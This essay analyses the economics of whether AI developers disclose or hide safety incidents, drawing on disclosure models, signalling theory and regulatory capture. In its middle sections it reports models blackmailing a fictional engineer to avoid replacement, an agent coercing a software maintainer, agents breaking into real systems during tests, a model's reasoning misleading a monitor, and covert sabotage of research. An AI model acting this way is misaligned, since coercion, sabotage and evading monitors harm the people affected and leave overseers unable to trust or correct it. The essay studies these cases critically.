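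Suppose the values again run from 0 to 100, but only half of the firms know their own. The uninformed firms have to stay silent. An informed firm stays silent if its value is below the price buyers pay for a silent firm, which is the average value of all silent firms. That price works out to about 41. In a group of 200 firms, the 100 uninformed ones are worth 50 each on average. About 41 of the 100 informed firms have values below 41, and these average about 21. The 141 silent firms together then average about 41, so no informed firm would gain by changing its choice.

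If 90% of firms know their value, silence looks more suspicious and the cutoff falls to about 24. In general, the cutoff is 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)), where q is the informed share. Even when 99% of firms are informed, those with values below about 9 stay silent. As more firms become informed, they disclose moderately bad news but still hide the worst. About 21 in every 100 firms hide their value when half are informed, and about 22 do when 90% are, because the larger number of informed firms offsets the lower cutoff.

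Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that the cutoff below which a firm withholds news falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received any.

An AI developer can plausibly say it didn't know about an incident, because its own checks can miss some. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the criminologists' term "dark figure", meaning the crimes missing from official counts, to these gaps and gives examples. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan for break-ins missed one of the four.

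The events of 2026 should have made a developer's silence a little more suspicious. After the break-ins in Irregular's tests, a customer might reasonably assume that any frontier developer that has searched its records has found something. If Dye's reasoning carries over, more of the moderately bad news will now come out. But unlike publishing an earnings forecast, publishing an AI incident can itself reduce what the company earns, through lawsuits and lost sales, so a developer has a reason to keep quiet even when everyone knows it has news.

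### Reasons not to look

A developer that never finds out about an incident doesn't have to choose between confessing and hiding it. If an outsider then discovers it, the developer pays D but not P, because it has covered nothing up. The table shows the expected cost of an incident that has already happened, using the earlier figures with B at $80 million.

| Chance that the incident comes out | Disclose it | Know and hide it | Never find out |
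|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $120 million | $50 million | $20 million |
| 24% | $120 million | $120 million | $48 million |
| 40% | $120 million | $200 million | $80 million |
| 70% | $120 million | $350 million | $140 million |

On these numbers, not finding out about a problem is always cheaper than hiding it, and cheaper than disclosing it when the chance of exposure is below 60%. The real cost of ignorance is higher, because a fault that nobody finds can go on causing incidents, and courts sometimes treat a company that deliberately avoided the facts as if it had known them. Still, a manager deciding whether to search old records can see the cost of the search, and of what it might turn up, more easily than the cost of an incident that hasn't happened yet.

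A law that requires disclosure can strengthen the incentive not to investigate. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite modeled this in 1985 for sellers who can test their products for free. Without a disclosure law, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and didn't like the result, so sellers test and publish. With the law, buyers can believe a seller who claims not to have tested, because hiding a result would be illegal, so the seller can safely skip the test.

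Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume more realistically that testing costs money. A firm that may keep a bad result quiet can limit its losses from testing. If it must publish every result, testing is worth less to it, and fewer firms will pay to test.

Dye's example illustrates the size of the effect. When half of firms are informed and disclosure is voluntary, buyers pay 41.4 for an untested product. A tested product sells for 58.6 on average, because the firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Testing is therefore worth about 17 points to the firm. If firms had to publish every result, tested and untested products would both sell for 50 on average, and testing would gain the firm nothing. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a firm still gains something from testing when it must publish the result, since it can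 adjust its price accordingly, but it gains less than under voluntary disclosure.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, either requiring disclosure or allowing silence can be the better rule. Requiring disclosure is clearly better for information that firms already have, but allowing silence leads them to gather more. A government could avoid this tradeoff if it could also regulate testing perfectly, but regulators know too little to do that. They give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

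The dilemma remains if firms are liable only for negligence, but disappears under strict liability, which applies even when a firm is not at fault. Porcaro's proposed ultrahazardous-activity rule for AI is based on this principle. Buyers are then compensated whether or not the firm was negligent, so they don't need to know the risk, while the firm can still use the information to set its price. This gives Porcaro's proposal only limited support, because Polinsky and Shavell consider customers harmed by what they bought, and the victims of the 2026 break-ins were mostly bystanders.

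AI developers can hardly stop testing altogether, because the tests that reveal dangerous abilities also show them how good their products are. OpenAI, for example, was measuring hacking ability when its models got into Hugging Face. A developer can much more easily leave its test records unread. Legal discovery already works a little like a disclosure law for a company that expects lawsuits, since the company may have to hand over whatever its staff write down.

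### The allegations about Meta's research

The most detailed public allegations that a technology company avoided knowing about harm concern children on Meta's social media and virtual reality products, not break-ins by AI models. On September 8, 2025, six current and former employees publicly alleged that Meta had blocked, altered and deleted safety research. The next day, Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee what he had seen there (Sattizahn, 2025, *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*).

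By Jason Sattizahn's account, Meta tightened its restrictions on research after another employee, Frances Haugen, revealed internal findings about teenagers' mental health in 2021. Researchers on sensitive subjects then needed a lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports. He said Meta also had outside contractors hold reports of harm to users so that it could claim not to know about them. In his first virtual reality studies, 44% of users reported harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Meta then removed questions about emotional harm from his research, he testified, because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he added that lawyers had often ruled out whole studies for the same reason.

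A week later, senators from both parties, whose offices had received documents from the whistleblowers, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The letter, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. Legal staff reportedly justified refusals partly by the need to avoid "actual knowledge" of children using the platform. The phrase matters because American privacy law places duties on a general-audience service once it actually knows that a user is under 13. If the allegation is true, Meta was choosing the last column of the table.

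Meta denied the allegations, which a spokesperson called "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" (Serino, *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*). The company said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, and had to delete some data under privacy law. Sattizahn replied that the whistleblowers had carried out many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they were complaining about. He also said privacy law did not require the deletion, since the researchers had interviewed a consenting mother and collected nothing that identified the child. The complaint is about which questions the lawyers took out, so the number of studies doesn't resolve it.

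Judges have disagreed about some of the evidence. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, from October 2025, concerns four documents from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta researchers passed on legal advice. Judge Yvonne Williams wrote that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability. She found probable cause to believe the advice furthered misconduct, which was enough to lift attorney-client privilege, but left open whether any misconduct had occurred. Meta responded that no findings "were deleted or destroyed", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

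In January 2026 two California courts considered the same documents and upheld the privilege. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, describes both rulings. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider. It found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. In July the D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's order stand. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the appeals court held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", so the appeal did not settle which courts were right.

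The other California ruling, from a state court in Los Angeles, held that a lawyer's advice about the direction of a client's future research is privileged as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. An AI developer could therefore take confidential advice not to study some danger. There would be no evidence to destroy because the study never began, and outsiders would see only that no study existed.

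In their brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argue that much of this advice is routine. Lawyers commonly warn employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion, and the brief cites a guide for corporate lawyers on how to avoid "the Internal Document from Hell". The groups are right that a careless phrase can mislead a jury, but an engineer who has learned not to write "this is negligence" may also hesitate to write that an alert looks serious.

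This evidence doesn't show that AI developers restrict their safety research in the same way, but it makes the incentive to do so look less theoretical. Sattizahn's chronology suggests that Meta may have tightened its controls because of Haugen's revelations. If so, the exposure led the company to learn less rather than publish more.

### The disclosures that did happen

Developers have disclosed a good deal, and much of this fits quite well with the model in which silence benefits them. When exposure is nearly certain, silence only adds the penalty for a cover-up, so even the most selfish company discloses. OpenAI was close to that position in July over Hugging Face, and again in August over the events in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

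OpenAI may have thought that its agents' activity on the German wiki was unlikely to be exposed. Nolan reports that unnamed employees told Reuters executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. The activity had stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI web addresses, and the outside researchers took this as a sign that staff had found out and intervened. If OpenAI was counting on secrecy, it misjudged the risk, because the posts were on a public website and roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

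These facts also fit OpenAI's explanation that it saw the wiki as a research finding. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report on the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when it arrived. If it arrived before Reuters published its story, OpenAI was keeping the news from the public but had told at least one regulator.

Fear of exposure is a weaker explanation for the six cases that OpenAI published on September 16, since outsiders were unlikely to notice them. But reporters had just exposed the company over the wiki, so it had unusually much to gain from looking open. The cases were also fairly mild. In Dye's model, firms publish middling news and withhold the worst, so these disclosures can't rule out that OpenAI withheld something worse.

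Anthropic's July announcement fits the case for silence least well. Once the company had notified the victims and Irregular, several outsiders knew, so going public added less risk than before. But a company following the table would not have searched its test records. OpenAI's admission may have made Anthropic think someone else would soon find the break-ins. If it still thought exposure unlikely, it must have expected to gain something by publishing, or cared about something other than money.

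## The case that publishing bad news pays

A developer that expects nobody to expose it may still publish bad news out of self-interest, if the benefits of candor outweigh the harms. Those benefits are B in the model of the choice between hiding and disclosing, and they could come from several sources. A bank about to give AI agents access to its own systems has reason to prefer a supplier that looks for faults, and so does a researcher choosing an employer. The company that speaks first also gets to frame the story first, as OpenAI did when it presented the Hugging Face break-in as a partnership with the victim.

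Developers can also benefit from warning each other. If a disaster at one would make customers wary of all developers, each gains when the others fix a shared fault. When Anthropic disclosed its July break-ins, it encouraged other laboratories to review their own tests. Bad news about a dangerous ability is also evidence that the product is powerful, which some buyers will like.

Michael Gerstenhaber, a product manager at Anthropic, gave a version of this argument before the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, quotes him as saying Anthropic shares its safety standards to pressure all the laboratories, in what the company calls a "race to the top". The race depends on customers and staff rewarding the leader, so they need some way to check whether a developer is as careful as it sounds.

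### Signals that a careless company couldn't afford

The economist Michael Spence analyzed the same difficulty in hiring in 1973. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, and every applicant will claim to be able. Suppose able people find it easier to earn a degree. If the extra pay graduates receive is worth the effort and expense of a degree for able people but not for anyone else, only able people will study for one. The employer can then trust the degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that reveals a hidden quality because it isn't worthwhile for people who lack that quality. Difficulty alone isn't enough, because an employer couldn't judge ability from a degree that was equally hard for everyone.

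Customers can't directly see how careful an AI developer is. Suppose, with invented figures, that they would give $100 million more business to a developer they believed to be careful. Searching all its test records costs a developer $10 million, and each incident it finds and publishes costs another $30 million in legal claims and lost sales. A careful developer with two incidents in its records pays $70 million and comes out $30 million ahead. A careless one with six would pay $190 million, more than the extra business is worth, so it doesn't search and publish. Customers can therefore treat a published search as a sign of care, even though it lists failures.

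This no longer works if the careless developer can publish two of its six incidents and hide the rest. It then pays the same $70 million as the careful developer and looks just as careful. The cover-up penalty discourages this, because at $300 million, a 10% chance of exposure would cancel the $30 million gain. An outside examiner with access to all the records would discourage it more.

The best-known disclosures of 2025 and 2026 differ a great deal in how cheaply a careless company could have copied them.

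### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and risks. In one test, the model read a fictional company's emails and learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It frequently threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer backed down. The software developer Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, called this one of the card's most entertaining details, and the press covered it heavily. Goldman reports that people on social media also attacked Anthropic over a test in which the model reported its users to the authorities. Some said such results made users distrust both the model and the company.

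In June Anthropic published a fuller study of 16 models from several developers. Each played an email assistant that was about to be replaced by a system with different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did not do so until the researchers adjusted the prompt. None of the models misbehaved when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals. The study was more informative than the original anecdote, and it also suited Anthropic because it shifted attention from Claude to the whole industry.

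David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called the blackmail study irresponsible. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline-grabbing result. He also said that blackmail was the only logical move in the scenario, that the models were following instructions, and that a year later nobody had seen such behavior outside a test.

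Anthropic concedes part of this. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's researchers as writing that "we forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". They deliberately removed other options, for instance by implying that nobody could reach the chief executive, to test whether safety training would hold when a model had no easy alternative. But no prompt told the models to blackmail anyone, and they often did so even when directly told not to.

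Sacks's point about the real world is also weaker now. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the volunteer in charge of a software library rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This is a single case, and nobody had threatened to replace the agent, but it was an attempt at coercion outside a test.

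Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute made a more careful criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers had a lot to gain from success, and they recorded their animals' most impressive signs without asking how many would have occurred by chance. One of them, Herb Terrace, eventually documented every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realizing it. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk seriously, which is why they want AI researchers to rely less on anecdotes and use proper control conditions. Anthropic's June study went some way toward this by including a control condition and publishing its rates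 and code.

However, the blackmail research is weak evidence that its developer is careful. A careless developer could also pay a few researchers to build a scenario in which its model does something alarming, then publish the result without examining any of its real operations. Nobody could sue over the incident, because the victim is fictional.

Repairing a fault in public is harder to imitate. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic said it had fixed the blackmail behavior, and The Jerusalem Post adds that, according to the company, models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward had not blackmailed anyone in tests. Any company can claim a perfect score on its own tests, but Anthropic had released the code for the original experiments, so outsiders could check the claim by running them on the new models.

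Goldman worried that the backlash would lead other developers to disclose less. She cited OpenAI, which released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google, which published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Both happened before the blackmail headlines, so the headlines didn't cause them.

### A spying campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's next famous disclosure concerned a real attack by outsiders. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude. Smith (2025) reported the company's claim that this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI.

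Anthropic also used the report to explain why anyone should keep building such models. It argued, in passages that the Takshashila Institution quotes, that the abilities the attackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for defense. The same document thus gave readers a warning about the product and a reason to buy it. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, discussed security professionals' skepticism about Anthropic's claims alongside the legitimate concerns the case raised, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*.

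A careless company could produce a single report of this kind without much effort, by waiting for the police or a victim to bring it a good case, but it would struggle to keep up a series without a team that looks for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed three such reports in 2025 and covers operations in seven areas, from cyberattacks to fraud. But Anthropic chooses which operations to write up, and in each account it appears as the company that stopped the attacker.

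### The model OpenAI decided not to release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Wall Street Journal had broken the story earlier that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), so it isn't clear what OpenAI would have announced on its own. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). It was weaker at staying within its authorized task and at reporting its work to users. The Journal did not identify the evaluations.

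A company loses more by giving up a launch than by describing a fault. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that users were promising to switch to Anthropic and that news of the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI was only trying to attract interest, but argued that many people working on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous and that investors were showing signs of reacting badly to talk about safety.

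How much the decision reveals about OpenAI depends on how good the model was. If customers would have loved it, shelving it meant giving up substantial revenue, which a careless company would be especially reluctant to do because it gives little weight to the harm avoided. But any company could shelve a disappointing model at little loss and give safety as the reason. Outsiders couldn't tell which kind of model this was. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it was giving up time and sales but not its whole investment.

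Some of OpenAI's other actions that summer are useful evidence because they cost money whether or not outsiders knew about them. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back some larger runs for longer. It also accepted a 20% increase in computing costs to monitor its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* treats that increase as a more reliable measure of the remaining risk than any launch claim. Monitoring costs a careless company as much as a careful one, but it is worth less to a company that doesn't intend to act on the alerts, so it is a reasonably good signal of care as long as outsiders can confirm that it exists.

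None of this protected OpenAI from criticism. It had launched the earlier GPT-6 Astra as "the world’s most intelligent and aligned model", and Transformer, a publication about AI, called that claim irresponsible, partly because the model was remarkably good at recognizing tests and might have behaved well only because it was being tested.

### Anthropic's second account of its break-ins

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on September 9, 2026, is the disclosure that a careless company would have found hardest to copy. It added a fourth break-in to the three disclosed in July, dating from January, three months before the earliest case the company had previously reported.

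Speaking first had let Anthropic frame the story, but it later had to withdraw its milder explanation publicly. In July it had described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. It now concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed, and that its wish to publish quickly had limited the first analysis.

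Several of the findings were unlikely to help sales. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehavior this severe in its tests before release. One kind of monitor it tried afterward would have missed the worst break-in, by Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. In a simulated version of an impossible exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still misbehaved about 30% of the time. Anthropic released the full record of the Mythos 5 run so that others could check its analysis.

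Anthropic also signed an agreement giving METR, the independent evaluator, eight weeks of access to staff and to records from outside the period of the break-ins, with an option to extend. In the invented example, METR would be the outside examiner that a company with four hidden incidents could not risk letting in. Before the review was complete, Anthropic came across the records that led it to the fourth break-in while putting together material for METR.

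This history also makes the September report less impressive as a voluntary act, because Anthropic had already admitted three break-ins and METR might have found the fourth if the company had kept quiet. The reception was mixed, but probably acceptable to the company. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, called the report "one of the more uncomfortable self-assessments" from a major laboratory that year, while Infosecurity Magazine ran a news story about the fourth break-in and the search that had missed it.

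### Warnings as advertising

Sacks's complaint about the blackmail study is part of a wider suspicion that Anthropic uses alarming stories to promote itself or to win favorable regulation. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports a post in which he described the regulatory effort as "fear-mongering". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to such criticism in August 2026, saying that AI companies faced a crisis of trust that no "glitzy marketing campaign" could solve (Fortune, 2026). He thought the most accurate criticism was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and that critics should make that point "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

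Amodei's answer changes the subject more than it rebuts the charge. A company can be sincere and still benefit from the publicity, and a sincere warning can contain the same facts as an advertisement. It therefore helps to look for facts that only a warning would include. The espionage report has few of them, since it makes Anthropic look both powerful and vigilant. The September assessment has many, because buyers gain no confidence in a product from learning that its maker's tests and one of its monitors failed.

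### What a list of failures can tell a reader

The number of failures a company publishes depends on how many occur, how much of its records it examines and what share of its findings it releases. Suppose one developer has 20 serious failures a year, examines half of its records and publishes 80% of what it finds. It will publish about eight. Another has 100 failures, examines 5% of its records and publishes 40% of what it finds, so it will publish about two. Judged by published failures, the first developer looks four times as bad, although it had a fifth as many failures.

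A published failure shows that such failures are possible, and the true total is at least as large as the published one. Published failures are a much less reliable basis for comparing companies or identifying trends. A sudden rise, for example, may only mean that a company installed a better monitoring tool. A company's choice of cases can mislead even when each account is accurate, for instance if it publishes faults it has already fixed and withholds the rest.

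Selective disclosure is easier to detect when a company describes how it searched as well as what it found. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and reported no other case of similar or worse severity. This account of the search is more useful to outsiders than one more incident would have been. The scan found all four known break-ins again, which is encouraging, but a scan that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about one time in sixteen, so some could remain. Anthropic also disclosed that it had left out an incident the UK AI Security Institute had reported while testing Mythos 5, and said it planned to assess that as well.

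Research results need the same caution. Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, put 12 models into a fictional research project that the model had reason to object to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while the other 11 models together acted covertly in one run out of 220. That gap may not mean Gemini is uniquely prone to sabotage, because the researchers had developed the scenario by trying it repeatedly on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that a low rate in another model may only mean they hadn't found the version of the scenario that would lead that model to sabotage the work. They published all 240 transcripts.

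### What company researchers leave out

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines which subjects companies choose to publish on. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems of AI in use, such as misinformation, persuasion, errors in medical or financial settings, and copyright violations.

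Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial and reputational reasons to play down such problems, and that they increasingly keep research findings to themselves. Their count fits that explanation but can't establish it, because nobody can count the papers companies chose not to publish. Universities, which don't sell chatbots, reached only 6%. This may be partly because outside researchers can't get companies' records of how people use their products and what goes wrong. The count also leaves out system cards, where Anthropic first described the blackmail.

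Even so, the pattern fits companies that publish bad news when it benefits them. A test in which a model blackmails a fictional executive makes the model look clever and harms no one who could sue, while a study showing that a product already on sale gives patients bad advice suggests the product is defective and could be used in court by the patients' lawyers.

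## Warnings and silence as ways to shape regulation

Lawmakers also read system cards and incident reports, or hear about them from reporters. If a developer publishes a test in which its model blackmails an engineer, lawmakers have a reason to pass a law that they wouldn't have if the developer had kept the test private. Some critics accuse large developers of publicizing danger to bring about rules that they can afford to follow and their rivals can't. Others accuse developers of playing danger down to avoid being regulated at all. Both tactics are much older than AI, and a company can use them together by warning about one danger while playing down another.

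### Rules that rivals can't afford

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $30 million a year. A company with $5 billion in sales would spend 0.6% of its revenue to comply, but ten small rivals with sales of $60 million each would have to spend half of theirs and would close. If the large company picks up $200 million of their business and keeps 40% of it as profit, it gains $80 million, or $50 million after the cost of complying.

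Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that most regulation ends up captured, because a government can do things for an industry that the industry can't do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors.

Few voters would support a law whose stated purpose was to protect a large company from competition. Bruce Yandle, who had worked as an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such laws pass anyway, using American bans on Sunday alcohol sales as an example. Baptists wanted the bans for moral reasons, while bootleggers wanted to sell illegally on Sundays without competition from shops. The Baptists supplied the public argument, and politicians could please both groups with the same vote.

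In the AI version of Yandle's story, people who fear the technology are the Baptists and the large developers are the bootleggers. The analogy is imperfect because a developer's staff may belong to both groups. Yandle's account can hold even if the Baptists are right about alcohol.

### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's answer

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to be open about what they were building. 404 Media quotes him describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied in a post on October 14 that Anthropic was fear-mongering as part of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", Pietsch reported. He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.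 Clark found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

A week later, Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic had always preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Anthropic had therefore supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm startups, since tens of thousands of them were its customers.

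The exemption is the best part of this answer. In the example above, it would spare all ten small rivals, and the large company would pay $30 million and gain nothing. Smaller companies that train models above a certain computing threshold still have to report critical safety incidents under SB 53, but few can afford that much computing. The law fully binds developers such as Google and Meta, which can pay for compliance at least as easily as Anthropic can. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could benefit from helping startups that build products on Claude, which are its customers, while hindering startups that train their own models, which are its competitors.

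Sacks's theory fits a later dispute better. On July 24, 2026, 25 companies published a letter in favor of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic didn't sign. Critics accused it of quietly lobbying to restrict such models, and Amodei replied that it had "never advocated for a ban", according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. Capital Brief reports that he did want mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as controls to keep advanced chips from authoritarian countries and a crackdown on distillation (training new models on the outputs of leading ones).

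These measures would probably burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. It already tests its models, other companies can use distillation to copy its work cheaply, and the chip controls would slow Chinese developers. But someone worried only about misuse might ask for the same measures, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

### Playing down a danger

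The tobacco industry is the standard example of a business that fought regulation by denying harm. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the main American cigarette companies said in a joint advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that they believed their products were not injurious to health. In 1963 the chief lawyer of one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 seven tobacco executives, including Brown & Williamson's, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. A company document from 1969 summarized the method as "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

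The same industry later provided an example of raising rivals' costs. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its smaller competitors opposed the law, complaining that limits on advertising and new products would protect Marlboro's lead.

Exxon's case is closer to AI because it concerned forecasts of a harm that had mostly not happened yet. In 2015 journalists found memos showing that the oil company had known since the late 1970s that its products could cause dramatic environmental effects before 2050. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared every global warming projection that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists had documented between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the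 method of comparison. On average they predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched what academic and government scientists were predicting.

Geoffrey Supran says in the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) that the company publicly exaggerated the uncertainties, criticized climate models and claimed not to know when anyone would be able to measure human-caused warming. ExxonMobil has long maintained that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. It can correctly point out that its scientists published some of this work in academic journals. But few voters read those journals, and many more saw advertisements such as the one ExxonMobil ran in 2000 under the heading "Unsettled Science". A company can therefore follow this strategy without keeping a finding secret, as long as the people who make the rules hear something more reassuring.

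### How AI companies have lobbied

OpenAI has given different audiences different accounts of the danger, though its accounts conflicted much less than Exxon's. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI models, and he signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. The company had argued in a 2022 paper sent to European officials that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The final law did not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same result, so it is unclear how much OpenAI influenced it.

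The two positions are compatible, because GPT-3 was a weak model by later standards and the licensing proposal concerned stronger ones. Opposing a rule is also different from hiding evidence. The comparison with Exxon would hold if OpenAI had findings that contradicted what it told European officials, but nobody has produced such findings.

More recently, people in the industry have tried to influence who writes the laws. In August 2025, a network of super PACs called Leading the Future launched with about $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. By April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million to the network,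 Sludge (2026) reported. They gave as individuals, so the donations are better evidence of what Brockman wants than of what OpenAI wants. Anthropic gave substantial backing to a rival network, Public First, which favors stronger safeguards.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and committees that favored regulation spent $19 million for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who told the two big AI companies that he "won’t be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of Bores's law.

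Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, and that most of the Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The spending may still benefit a donor if a lawmaker who has seen $8 million spent against Bores decides not to regulate AI, but election results can't measure that.

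### Whether a company backs rules that bind it

A company's warning can be true even if the company would profit from the rule it supports. In the 1970s DuPont, the largest maker of the refrigerant gases known as CFCs, disputed the evidence that they damaged the ozone layer. In 1986 it supported international limits. DuPont was well placed to sell substitutes, and historians disagree about how much that influenced its decision, but the ozone layer was thinning regardless of the company's motives.

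Motive matters more when outsiders can't check the warning, for example because the evidence is a test of an unreleased model. They have to decide how far to trust the company, and how it responds to regulation gives them some clues. A sincere company should be willing to accept rules that put it at some disadvantage.

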